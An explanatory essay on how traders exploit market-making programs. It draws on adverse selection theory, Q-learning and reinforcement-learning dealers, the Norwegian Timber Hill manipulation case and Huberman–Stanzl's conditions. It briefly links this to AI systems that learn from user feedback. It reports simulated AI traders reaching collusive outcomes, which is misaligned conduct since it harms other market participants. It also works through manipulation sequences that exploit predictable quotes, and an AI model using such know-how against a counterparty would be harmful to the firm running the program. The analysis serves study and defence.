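# How strategic counterparties exploit learning agents: market makers, adversarial training and AI systems that learn from feedback

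## Market makers, learning agents and strategic counterparties

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell an asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Computer programs now do much of this work. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, cite estimates that algorithms set the price in about 42% of trades in one sample of stocks and 60% in one sample of currencies. Until recently, these programs followed rules that people wrote. Newer ones learn by adjusting their prices according to how earlier trades turned out.

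Learning helps a trading program keep up with a changing market, but it also gives the people on the other side of its trades some influence over what it does next, and some of them can profit from that influence. The same problem arises outside finance, since recommendation systems learn from clicks and chatbots learn from users' ratings. In all these cases, the counterparty is whoever trades or interacts with the program, and a strategic counterparty chooses its actions with the program's response in mind.

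### A short trading sequence

A market maker's bid is the price at which it offers to buy, and its ask is the price at which it offers to sell. The spread is the gap between the two, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them. Market makers post their offers as limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. Someone in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the best offer available. *Types of Orders*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a market order guarantees the trade but not the price.

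Suppose a market maker starts with no cash and no shares, and quotes a bid of 100.00 and an ask of 100.50. Every trade is for ten shares.

| Event | Cash | Inventory | Mid-price | Mark-to-market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0 | 100.25 | 0.00 |
| A first seller arrives; the maker buys at 100.00 | −1,000.00 | 10 | 100.25 | 2.50 |
| A buyer arrives; the maker sells at 100.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 100.25 | 5.00 |
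| A second seller arrives; the maker buys at 100.00 | −995.00 | 10 | 100.25 | 7.50 |
| The mid-price falls by 1.00 | −995.00 | 10 | 99.25 | −2.50 |
| A buyer arrives; the maker sells at 99.40 | −1.00 | 0 | 99.25 | −1.00 |

Inventory is the quantity of the asset that the maker holds, and it is negative if the maker has sold more than it owned. The last column is cash plus inventory times the current price. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use this mark-to-market value to track a market maker's profit. Any change in it has two parts:

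change in value = (earnings on trades, measured from the mid-price) + (inventory × change in the mid-price)

Each of the first three trades earned 2.50, which is ten shares times half the spread. The fall in price then cost the maker 10.00, as much as four such trades earn. This is why market makers try not to hold much inventory. In the last row, the maker is selling its shares. With the mid-price at 99.25, it would normally ask 99.50, but it has lowered both quotes by 0.10 to attract a buyer. This shift is called skew, and here it cost the maker 1.00.

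### How an agent learns from trades

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a good policy by trial and error. The policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. After acting, the agent receives a numerical reward, which a learning rule uses to change the policy. *An Electronic Market-Maker* (Chan and Shelton, 2001) treats a trading day as an episode, which is one complete run of the interaction. In its framework, the agent observes information such as its inventory and the recent excess of buy orders over sell orders, moves its quotes, and earns a reward that depends on its profit.

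Even that reward must be defined carefully. Chan and Shelton point out that if the agent valued its shares at its own quotes, it could earn reward by raising its price whenever it held shares. The reward needs to use an outside price, such as other dealers' quotes or the day's closing price.

Colliard and colleagues studied market makers that use Q-learning, one of the simplest learning rules. The agent keeps an estimate of the profit from each price it might charge. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. After each client, it updates the estimate for the price it charged to a weighted average of the old estimate and the profit it just made. Suppose the estimate is 2.00 for an ask of 100.50 and 1.50 for an ask of 100.75, and the newest result gets a weight of one tenth. A loss of 8.00 at 100.50 lowers that estimate to 0.9 × 2.00 − 0.1 × 8.00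 = 1.00. Because of that one trade, the next client faces an ask of 100.75 instead of 100.50, unless the agent experiments.

Many agents stop learning once they are in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix": developers train a policy, freeze it on release, and retrain it when performance has slipped too far. The Go program AlphaGo played its match against Lee Sedol with a frozen policy. Some systems do keep learning. The makers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool with more than 400 million requests a day, collect users' reactions and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. The ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers with riders using a system that learns from the outcomes of its own matches. Behdin and colleagues want more systems to work this way. They restrict their argument to settings where the reward signal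 exists and can be trusted, and a strategic counterparty is a reason not to trust it.

The line between frozen and updating agents is also less sharp than it sounds. Periodic retraining on logged interactions is a slow form of updating. An agent that has stopped exploring can also still change its behavior, but only in one direction. In one of Colliard and colleagues' experiments, market makers had stopped trying new prices but kept updating their profit estimates. When the researchers raised the cost of trading with better-informed clients, the agents soon raised their prices. When the researchers lowered that cost, the agents kept their prices, because the higher profits only confirmed their existing choice.

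### Best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses.

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. No opponent can beat a player who does this on average. Spooner and Savani rely on the same property when they model market making as a zero-sum game against an adversary. A market maker that plays its equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited, meaning that no opponent can push its expected result below the equilibrium value.

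Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability loses nothing on average, but also wins nothing on average from weak players. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, observe that the winners of real tournaments are never equilibrium players. To profit from an opponent who favours rock, a player has to choose paper more than a third of the time, which an opponent can exploit by playing scissors. A learning agent takes the same risk whenever it adapts to the opponents it has met so far. How much it can lose depends on the learning rule and on the benchmark used to measure the loss.

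### Three sources of profit

A counterparty can profit from what an agent does not know, how it predictably responds, or how it learns. All three are possible in the trading sequence above.

Suppose the second seller had heard bad news about the company before the market maker's quotes reflected it. The seller received 100.00 for shares that were soon worth 99.25, a gain of 7.50 on ten shares, and the maker lost the same amount. Economists call this adverse selection, which means losing money by trading with people who know more about the asset's value. The seller didn't need to understand how the maker behaves, because any open offer to buy at 100.00 would have produced the same gain.

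Now suppose the seller has heard no news but has noticed that this market maker lowers both quotes after buying. The seller can sell a few shares to push the quotes down, then buy a larger number at the reduced ask. The seller can do this even if the market maker's policy is frozen throughout. Whether it is profitable depends on how far the quotes move compared with the spread the seller gives up.

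A counterparty can profit from an agent's learning only if the agent's policy changes. In the Q-learning example, a single loss raised the agent's ask from 100.50 to 100.75. A rival dealer that could cause such a loss would gain, because it could then charge clients 100.70 and still offer the better price.

Steering a learner can benefit it, but becomes exploitation when the steering player gains at the learner's expense. Shoham and colleagues write that "in a multi-agent setting one cannot separate learning from teaching," and describe a repeated game in which one player chooses between Up and Down. Down gives that player a higher payoff than Up whatever the other player does. If the first player keeps choosing Down, the second learns to answer with Left, and they receive 2 and 1 per round, respectively. If the first player keeps choosing Up, the second learns to answer with Right, and both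 benefit as the payoffs rise to 3 and 2.

A scheme may draw on several of these sources at once. One way to separate them is to ask what would end the profit. Freezing the market maker's policy ends any profit from its learning, but its responses to orders stay predictable. If its quotes ignored other people's orders, the profit from those responses would end too, but the maker would be badly exposed to informed traders because it would never correct a wrong price. A market maker therefore has good reason to react to orders, and those reactions make manipulation possible. Manipulation here means acting to change another agent's behaviour and then profiting from the change.

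### When a fixed rule looks like learning

Some market makers are hard to classify as either learning agents or fixed policies. *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, by Das, describes one that keeps a probability for each possible value of a stock, in steps of one cent. A buy order makes the values above the ask more probable, a sell order makes the values below the bid more probable, and the program recalculates its quotes after each order. Das calls this learning, and the estimate does follow the stock's true value as it changes. But the program always revises its estimate with the same formula, so the same sequence of orders from the same starting point would always produce the same quotes. One could equally well call it a fixed policy whose input is the history of orders.

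Mathematics does not settle which description is right. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. They prove that there are infinitely many ways to describe any such agent as searching through a set of other policies. Whether the agent counts as having stopped learning depends on which set one picks.

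For a counterparty, and for whoever owns the agent, it matters more how long a change lasts and who else meets it. Chan and Shelton's simulation contains a short-lived change and a lasting one. Within a day, their market maker quotes a single price and moves it by one unit whenever buy orders outnumber sell orders, or the reverse, by some threshold. A misleading order can push the price away from the true value, but informed traders push it back. Take a threshold of one, and let informed traders account for half of all events and uninformed traders for 40%. A price that is one unit too high then moves back with probability 0.7 at each step and further away with probability 0.2. (The remaining events are changes in the true value.)

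The learning rule sets the threshold over 2,000 simulated days. The most profitable threshold rises with the amount of uninformed trading. It is one when there are fewer than about 0.3 uninformed buy orders for each informed order, two from there up to about 1.1, and three beyond that. Someone who sent enough random orders during training could in principle teach the agent to use a threshold of three. The agent would then react slowly to any informed trader on every later day. In the simulation, the traders who send random orders have no such aim.

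It therefore makes sense to call a change in an agent's behavior a response if it fades with the interaction or later orders correct it, and learning if it outlasts the interaction and reaches other counterparties. By this test, Das's market maker responds, while those of Colliard and colleagues learn. The difference is one of degree, because Das's quotes are open to everyone, so an error also affects the next trader while it lasts.

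The same question comes up with language models. Behdin and colleagues note that one can in principle view a model's use of its context, the text it has in front of it, as a kind of continual learning. What a user writes there normally affects only that conversation. If the developer later trains the model on the conversation, the user's text can affect the answers everyone gets.

### Market making as a test case

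Market making is a good setting for studying these problems because the damage can be measured in money. A market maker also has little choice over whom it trades with. The SEC's *Market Maker* entry describes a firm that stands ready to trade "on a regular and continuous basis at a publicly quoted price", so counterparties can watch its quotes and choose when to trade. Economic theory also provides a benchmark. Colliard and colleagues, for instance, could compare their agents' prices with the competitive price that a standard model predicts.

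*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) identifies Chan and Shelton's program as the first market maker to use reinforcement learning and places most of the later work after 2018. In 2018, Spooner, Fearnley, Savani and colleagues trained agents on eight months of records for ten stocks in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*. Plain profit was a poor reward, probably because gains and losses on inventory swamped the earnings from the spread. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for favourable price moves and kept the full penalty for unfavourable ones. On data not used in training, their final agent earned more than a simple fixed-distance quoting rule on seven of the ten stocks and held less inventory on all ten.

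Their simulator replayed recorded orders, which the agent's quotes could not influence, so no trader in it could notice and exploit the agent's behaviour. Spooner and Savani's 2020 game replaced the recorded orders with a mathematical model of the market, in which an adversary that gains from the market maker's losses can change the trading conditions at every step.

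## Losing to traders who know more

In the trading sequence above, the seller who had heard bad news profited from adverse selection. The name comes from the way a market maker's customers select themselves. People with good news choose to buy from it, and people with bad news choose to sell to it.

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) presents the standard model of the problem. The model leaves out fees, inventory costs and every other expense, so any gap between the bid and the ask must come from adverse selection alone.

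### A worked example

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 90 or 110, with equal chance. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. Thirty percent of them are informed: they know the value, and buy if it is 110 or sell if it is 90. The other 70% buy or sell at random for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. The market maker knows these proportions but cannot tell the customers apart. (Glosten and Milgrom's own example has the same structure, with values of 1 and 11.)

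If the market maker quotes 100 for both buying and selling, it breaks even on the uninformed customers and loses 10 to each informed one. Its average loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 per trade.

To avoid this loss, it has to set its ask at what the asset is worth on average given that somebody has just bought it. If the value is 110, a buy order arrives with probability 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, because all the informed customers and half of the uninformed ones buy. If the value is 90, only half of the uninformed customers buy, and the probability is 0.35. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so after a buy order the probability of 110 is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65. This gives

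ask = 0.65 × 110 + 0.35 × 90 = 103

and the same reasoning for a sell order gives a bid of 97. At these prices, the 30 informed customers in every 100 gain 7 each, or 210 in total. The 70 uninformed customers lose 3 each on average, which is also 210. The market maker breaks even, and the informed traders' profit comes from the uninformed ones.

After the first buy order, the market maker starts again with a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5. A second buy would raise it to 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or about 0.775, so the next ask is about 105.50. A sell order would cancel the first buy, so the next bid is 100. In this example only the excess of buys over sells matters:

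| Buys minus sells so far | Probability of 110 | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 97.00 | 103.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 100.00 | 105.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 103.00 | 107.30 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 105.50 | 108.45 | 2.95 |

The spread narrows as the market maker becomes more certain. Glosten and Milgrom's formula implies that the market maker needs about 25 trades on average to become 99% sure of the value. They also calculate that if the share of informed traders doubles from 10% to 20%, the spread at any given belief roughly doubles, but the quotes approach the true value in about a quarter of the time.

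A spread cannot always cover the loss to informed traders. The uninformed customers above trade at any price, but in a second version of the model they drop out as the ask rises, which leaves a larger share of informed buyers. If 30% of traders are informed and an asset is worth either 1 or 11, with a one-in-ten chance of 11, there is no ask at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss. In some cases both sides of the market close. With no trades to correct the market maker's estimate, the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

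### Why the market maker has to learn

The market maker in this example could break even without learning anything. If the value is 110 and the quotes stay fixed at 97 and 103, the market maker loses 7 on each sale and gains 13 on each purchase. Sales make up 65% of its trades and purchases 35%, so its losses and gains cancel. But this works only if it has no competitors and the value never changes.

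Suppose a rival learns from the first buy order and moves its quotes to 100 and 105.50. Sellers will now go to the rival, which pays 100 instead of 97, while buyers will go to the market maker that still sells at 103. After a second buy order, the asset is worth 105.50 on average, so the market maker loses 2.50 by selling at 103.

Or suppose there is no rival, but news raises the value to 120. Informed customers gain 17 per trade, while uninformed ones still lose 3 on average. The market maker loses 0.3 × 17 − 0.7 × 3 = 3 per trade until it changes its quotes.

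So a market maker has to let orders move its prices to stay in business. Some have no other source of price information. *ZeroSwap* (2023), for example, presents market-making algorithms for decentralised finance that estimate an asset's outside price without a price feed. Since the market maker can't tell who sent an order, an uninformed purchase raises its ask as much as an informed one does, and so would a purchase made only to raise the ask.

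### Is adverse selection exploitation?

One can argue that an informed trader exploits the market maker. The trader gains what the market maker loses, and the trade happens only because the market maker doesn't know something. On this argument, profiting from someone's ignorance at their expense is exploitation.

The informed trader gains 7 per trade at the break-even quotes. The market maker loses that amount on the trade, but it has set its quotes to cover such losses, so over many trades it breaks even. Glosten and Milgrom point out that the ask equals what the market maker will think the asset is worth once somebody has bought it, so it has no reason to regret the sale. The uninformed customers are worse off, because without informed traders they could have bought and sold at 100.

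The step from ignorance to exploitation is weaker. In game theory, exploitability is how much an opponent can gain beyond a stated benchmark. The natural benchmark here is the trader's gain against a market maker that has the same information and quotes as well as possible. An informed trader gains 7 from that market maker and 10 from one that quotes 100. Only the extra 3 comes from the second market maker's poor pricing. The other 7 is the cost of trading with strangers who may know more, which a market maker can avoid entirely only by not trading.

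Adverse selection also differs from manipulation in that an informed purchase gives the market maker accurate evidence of the asset's value. The purchase raises the ask from 103 to 105.50, closer to the real value of 110, without changing the rule that sets the quotes. The informed trader's next purchase then costs more, so informed traders would do better if the market maker did not learn at all.

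For the same reason, though, an informed trader who wants to trade many times has to consider how each order will move the quotes. Buying slowly or in small amounts may keep the price low for longer. Each order is still true evidence, but the trader now chooses how much evidence to release based on how the market maker will respond. Each customer in Glosten and Milgrom's model just compares the current quote with what the asset is worth to them. Adverse selection of that kind is a business cost, and it seems wrong to call it exploitation unless the market maker has priced it badly. A trader who rations orders to keep the quotes wrong is closer to a manipulator.

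### Market makers that learn from informed traders

In 2005, Das tested how well a program can price adverse selection. The test ran the market maker described earlier, which keeps a probability for every possible value of a stock, in 200 simulations of 50,000 steps each. The stock's value changed about once every 1,000 steps, typically by tens of cents. After a change the program widened its spread, and within about 30 trades it had caught up with the informed traders.

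In a market where 70% of traders had slightly inaccurate inside information, the program lost 0.06 cents per step with quotes meant to break even, at an average spread of 0.35 cents. Moving each quote outward by one cent widened the average spread to 2.28 cents and turned the loss into a profit of 1.17 cents per step.

But Das told the program whenever the value had changed, though not by how much or in which direction. In another test, the program had to guess when the value had changed from runs of mostly buy or mostly sell orders. It lost 0.66 cents per step, while a program that was told about the changes earned 0.77 cents. The losing program did worse even though its average spread was nearly twice as wide. After a long quiet period, it has put almost all of its probability on a few prices, so it takes many contrary orders to shift its estimate.

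*A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) tried to correct this overconfidence with a program that doubles its uncertainty when recent trades are more one-sided than its current estimate can plausibly explain. The researchers tested it in a simulated prediction market, where people trade shares whose payout depends on a future event. In this simulation, each share paid between 0 and 100. They compared the program with a standard formula that sets the price from the number of shares sold so far and guarantees a limit on the market maker's total loss.

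| Average over 1,000 simulations | Learning program | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, moderate changes in value | 2,081 | −2,457 |
| Profit, changes to any value from 0 to 100 | 603 | −1,898 |
| Largest single loss, changes to any value | 50,184 | 8,384 |

The learning program did better on average, but its worst loss was about six times as large. The simulated traders behind that loss bought when the price was below their own valuation and sold when it was above, and had no strategy for causing it. Against people who are trying to cause losses, the worst case matters more than the average. Brahma and colleagues quote Robin Hanson, who devised the formula, warning that a market-making program "runs the risk of being out-smarted by human traders".

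Both of these programs begin with a roughly correct model of how informed traders behave, but the Q-learning dealers that Colliard and colleagues studied begin without one. In each of 1,000 runs, two dealers competed for a million clients, one after another, choosing from 139 possible prices. The asset was worth 0 or 4, and the clients' willingness to pay depended partly on its value. The break-even ask, which was high enough to cover the dealers' losses to better-informed clients, was 2.68. The dealers learned to charge far more, 4.97 on average, and ended up above the break-even ask in every run.

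The dealers overcharged because they failed to learn that undercutting each other was more profitable. When both dealers charge 5.00, each earns 0.30 per client on average. A dealer that cut its price to 4.90 would earn 0.59. But at that price a single client brings in nothing, 0.90 or 4.90, and a dealer tries each price at random only about 90 times in the whole run. Its results are so few and so noisy that it often fails to notice that the lower price is better.

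Adverse selection reduced this overcharging. Colliard and colleagues ran a second version in which clients were just as likely to buy at any given price, but their purchases revealed nothing about the asset. In that version, the dealers charged less, but their markup over the break-even price was larger. Informed clients buy less often in the cases where the dealer would make 4.90, so the dealer's results vary less and it learns more easily that undercutting is profitable.

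In another experiment, two clients arrived before the dealers learned what the asset was worth. After the first client bought, the dealers raised their price for the second by more than the Glosten–Milgrom calculation justifies. When the first client did not buy, they lowered it by less than they should have. Each situation came up in only some rounds, so the dealers had less practice with it. The overreaction cost them nothing here because each client could only accept or refuse one price, but it would be more of a problem with a client who could buy first and return later to sell.

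### Informed traders that learn

In the studies discussed so far, the informed traders follow simple fixed rules. In *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, a student project at MIT, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an informed trader by reinforcement learning. It traded against a single market maker, which followed a fixed rule for adjusting its prices in response to orders and its own inventory. The trader had a more accurate estimate of the asset's final value than the market maker and could buy or sell up to 200 shares at each step. Over 3,000 episodes, it learned to make a steady average profit.

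The trained program did not send its largest orders when the price was very far from its estimate. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a way to hide the program's information, which a large order would reveal by moving the price. This is the rationing described above, and a program rewarded only for its final wealth could well have discovered it. But very large gaps between the price and the estimate may have been rare in training, in which case the program's choices there might mean little.

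The researchers then replaced the fixed market maker with two that learned. In the test round they show, the informed trader still made money and the market makers earned roughly nothing, about as Glosten and Milgrom's theory predicts for competing dealers. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the public quotes whether a market contained an informed trader. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing. If this holds more widely, market makers can't expect to spot and avoid informed traders, though one classifier's failure is weak evidence that nothing could detect them.

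The market maker may receive even less information when several traders are learning. Dou et al. (2025) found that AI traders could reach collusive outcomes in a wide range of simulated markets, which made prices less informative and trading more difficult. According to Colliard and colleagues' description of this work, informed traders in noisier markets sent smaller orders and made larger average profits. This is stronger evidence for rationing than the student project, because here the traders gained from holding back.

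### A market maker that knows about its customer's order

The market maker can also have the advantage. Large investors usually split a big order into small pieces and trade them over time, because trading it all at once would move the price too much. The price still drifts up during a large purchase and down during a large sale. A market maker that knows such an order is under way can buy before the price rises or sell before it falls.

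Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) tested whether a reinforcement-learning market maker could learn this in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*. In their simulated market, each order, including the agents' own, makes further orders more likely. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by how much the profit varies. A market maker trained with no large order in the market had a Sharpe ratio of 129 when it traded under the same conditions. When it faced an order that traded nearly twice as much as the rest of the market combined, its ratio fell to −96 for a buy order and −92 for a sell order.

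The researchers then trained a market maker in a busier market where the split-up order made up about 5% of the volume. They also gave the market maker a signal showing whether the order was active and whether it was buying or selling. In 20 test runs of each kind, they compared the market maker's performance before and during the order.

| Sharpe ratio | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
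| Large purchase | 39.63 | 150.43 |
| Large sale | 38.18 | −4.96 |

The market maker profited from the upward drift and did badly in the downward one, although it had been told the direction in both cases. It may have done badly partly because it had learned to own the asset whenever the order was active. During training, it typically held 6 units during a large purchase, but it also held 4 during a large sale, when the price was falling. More training did not help, because its typical holding then settled at 2 units in both cases, and the researchers used the earlier version for their tests.

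It is also unclear whether the investor lost anything. The large purchase cost 0.24 basis points (hundredths of a percent) more than it would have at the starting price, and the large sale brought in 2.31 basis points less. Without the market maker, the figures had been 7.05 and 10.36. The two sets are hard to compare because in the later tests the order started halfway through the session and had only half as long to move the price. But they don't indicate that the market maker profited at the investor's expense. Jafree and colleagues suggest that it may have earned the money by supplying quotes and managing its inventory more efficiently.

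They call this adverse selection, with the investor as the victim. The market maker knew what another trader was about to do but, unlike the informed traders in the Glosten–Milgrom case, had no special knowledge of what the asset was worth. The other trader followed a fixed schedule regardless of how anyone responded.

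## Quotes that react to trades and inventory

Market makers raise their quotes after selling and lower them after buying, to protect themselves against informed traders and to manage their inventory. The rule they use to adjust their quotes determines whether a trader who knows nothing about the asset can profit from these changes.

### The Avellaneda–Stoikov rule

The standard formula for skewing quotes comes from *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008). Spooner and Savani later built their adversarial game on the paper's model. In this model, the market maker buys and sells one share at a time until a closing time T. The mid-price s moves at random and orders carry no information about it, so the only risk is that the price moves while the market maker holds inventory.

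The rule first works out a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to the market maker given what it already holds:

reservation price = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here q is the inventory, σ is the volatility of the price, T − t is the time left, and γ measures how much the market maker dislikes risk. The rule then places the bid and the ask at equal distances below and above this price, with a total spread of

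spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where k measures how quickly customers disappear as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulation uses s = 100, γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and k = 1.5. Under their assumptions, with one unit of time left, a market maker values the risk of holding q shares until the close at ½γσ²(T − t)q², or 0.20 × q². The first share adds 0.20 to this amount and the second adds 0.60. A market maker with one share would therefore pay at most 99.40 for another and accept as little as 99.80 for the one it has. The reservation price is the midpoint, 99.60, and each further share lowers it by another 0.40.

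The logarithmic term in the spread formula comes from a trade-off between earning more per trade and trading more often. A market maker that didn't mind risk would set its quotes 1/k, or 0.67, away from the mid-price on each side. With these values the logarithmic term is 1.29, so the full spread is 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69.

With no inventory, the market maker bids 99.15 and asks 100.85. After buying one share, it bids 98.75 and asks 100.45. The ask is now much closer to the mid-price than the bid is, so in this model buyers arrive about 3.3 times as often as sellers.

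Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule with one that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. Over 1,000 simulations, skewing the quotes lowered the average profit from 68.4 to 65.0 and roughly halved its standard deviation, from 12.7 to 6.6.

### Trying to profit from the skew

Suppose a trader sells this market maker five shares, one by one, and then buys them back. The mid-price stays at 100 and the time left stays at one unit.

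| Market maker's inventory before the sale | Trader sells at | Trader buys the same share back at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15 | 100.45 |
| 1 | 98.75 | 100.05 |
| 2 | 98.35 | 99.65 |
| 3 | 97.95 | 99.25 |
| 4 | 97.55 | 98.85 |

The trader makes the purchases from the bottom of the table up. The trader's sales push the ask down from 100.85 to 98.85, well below the mid-price, but the trader still loses about 6.45 overall, or 1.29 per share.

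The loss is the same in every row because selling a share and buying it back move the market maker's inventory between the same two levels. The sale moves the quotes by 0.40 in the trader's favour, but the trader pays the spread of 1.69, so the pair of trades loses 1.29. Changing the order of the trades doesn't help, because a trader who ends up with no shares must have moved the market maker's inventory up through each level as often as down, and each such pair loses the same amount. Random movements in the mid-price make the result less certain but don't improve it on average.

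This skew is entirely predictable, and a trader can move it at will, but it offers no profit from a round trip.

### The Timber Hill case

A real market maker on the Oslo stock exchange was less well protected. According to the Supreme Court of Norway's judgment of 2 May 2012 (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), two day traders who did not know each other both noticed that the bid and the ask for a few thinly traded shares moved automatically after any trade. The quotes moved regardless of how many shares had changed hands, even if the trade had used up only part of the quantity on offer.

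The quotes came from a program run by Timber Hill, which specialised in automated trading. According to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, Timber Hill was a unit of the American broker Interactive Brokers. The program usually quoted both a buy price and a sell price all day.

The traders first bought a fairly large block at the undisturbed ask, and the program then raised both quotes. Next they bought a few shares at the higher ask, leaving most of the offered quantity. The program withdrew the rest and raised its quotes again. The traders repeated these small purchases until the bid was high enough, then sold everything back to the program, each time selling the full quantity it was bidding for. The quotes fell after each sale, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling a block and pushing the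 price down before buying it back.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. The quotes start at 99 and 100, and both move by 0.50 after any trade.

| Trader's order | Price | Trader's cash | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 100.00 | −100,000 | 99.50 / 100.50 |
| Buy 10 | 100.50 | −101,005 | 100.00 / 101.00 |
| Buy 10 | 101.00 | −102,015 | 100.50 / 101.50 |
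| Buy 10 | 101.50 | −103,030 | 101.00 / 102.00 |
| Buy 10 | 102.00 | −104,050 | 101.50 / 102.50 |
| Sell 1,000 | 101.50 | −2,550 | 101.00 / 102.00 |
| Sell 40 | 101.00 | 1,490 | 100.50 / 101.50 |

The trader ends with no shares and a profit of 1,490. The 40 shares from the small purchases lose 10 in total, while the block gains 1,500. The block breaks even after one small purchase, and each further purchase adds 500 to its gain.

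On the real exchange, the traders had to work quickly, often finishing the whole sequence in a few minutes, because another buyer or seller could have spoiled it. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008 and the other with 30. The first made NOK 243,000 and the second NOK 156,442 before brokerage, an average of between NOK 5,000 and NOK 6,000 per instance. Some of the attempts lost money.

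The court described the program as following a pre-programmed pattern. Nothing in the judgment indicates that the program's quotes depended on its inventory or that it learned from its trades. The exploitation relied on a predictable response and lasted for months, partly because the program did not learn. It became impossible once Timber Hill dropped the adjustment.

#### From conviction to acquittal

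Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to forfeit NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

The traders had a good argument that they had deceived nobody, since their trades were real, they risked their own money, and they gave no false information. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, still found that the wording of the legal ban covered their conduct. Ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, but these two had bought shares in the second phase to create the swing. The dissent agreed with this reading, but the judges divided over whether the case fell under an unwritten exception for conduct that the law literally covers but was never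 meant to punish.

Webster concluded, "under tvil" (with doubt), that it did. Experts and other market participants regarded the method as acceptable. The traders were small, had acted openly, and had helped remove an inefficiency from the market. Because they mostly bought less than the quantity on offer, other traders had little reason to think the price was too low. Webster also argued that a firm may sensibly choose an imperfect program and accept that rational counterparties will profit from its flaws. Making it a crime for other investors to adapt to such a program would be problematic.

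Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought the traders had no legitimate purpose, since they created an artificial price only to profit from it. Tønder rejected the comparison with outwitting an unskilled trader, because a person would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program would carry on until somebody responsible for it discovered the fault. Tønder also doubted that only Timber Hill was harmed, because a manager at the bank DnB NOR had repeatedly contacted the exchange and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

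Tønder's comparison explains why the traders could take so much money from the program, but it also suggests that the program's owner, Timber Hill, was in the best position to prevent the loss. The firm could have limited the damage by monitoring the program's results, and the fix was a change to one rule.

### Which price responses are safe

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) derive the general condition that rules out such profits. They call a series of trades in which total purchases equal total sales a round trip, and a round trip with a positive expected profit a price manipulation. They also separate a trade's permanent effect on later prices from its temporary effect, which changes only the price of that trade.

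Their main result is that the permanent effect must be proportional to the size of the trade, as long as the market responds in the same way at all times. If buying q shares moves the price by U(q), then U(q) must equal λq for some fixed λ that is not negative. The proof describes how to profit from any other response:

- If purchases move the price more than equally large sales do, a trader can buy in several steps and sell in the same number of steps.
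- If one large trade moves the price less than the same quantity in small pieces, the trader can buy in pieces and sell in one block.
- If one large trade moves the price more than the pieces would, the trader can buy in blocks and sell in pieces.

The Timber Hill program had the second of these weaknesses. With the invented quotes above, ten purchases of 10 shares each cost 10,225 in total and raise the bid from 99 to 104. Selling all 100 shares at once then brings in 10,400, for a profit of 175. If the quotes instead moved by 0.50 for every 1,000 shares, and proportionately less for smaller trades, the sequence in the table would lose about 540.

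Even if quotes move in proportion to trade size, a trader can profit from those moves when the spread is too narrow. Suppose a market maker bids 99.90, asks 100.00, and moves both quotes by 0.50 for each share traded. A trader can buy one share at 100.00, which raises the bid to 100.40, and then sell it back at that price. Huberman and Stanzl therefore also require the gap between the buying and selling prices for a given quantity to be at least as large as the permanent price move that a trade of that size causes.

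The Avellaneda–Stoikov quotes meet both requirements when the time left is fixed, since each share moves them by 0.40 and the spread is 1.69. If a programmer mistakenly made the quotes move by 0.40 per order instead of per share, a trader could sell 1,000 shares at 99.15, sell four more one at a time to push the quotes down, and then buy everything back for a profit of about 305.

#### When the response changes over time

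A market maker that learns may respond strongly to orders at first and weakly later, or the reverse. This change can leave it open to manipulation even if its response is proportional to order size at every moment. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10 and rises by 1 for each share bought in the first two periods, but trades in the third period do not move it. A trader who buys 10 shares in the first period pays 20 each, because the purchase raises the price. Another 10 in the second period cost 30 each. The trader then sells all 20 at 30 in the third period and makes 100.

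If a market's response weakens quickly enough, a trader can push the price up while the market is sensitive and sell when it no longer reacts. In their model, a response that grows stronger does not offer this opportunity when trades have only permanent effects. Someone testing a learning market maker for this weakness would have to examine how its reactions change over time, as well as its quotes on a given day.

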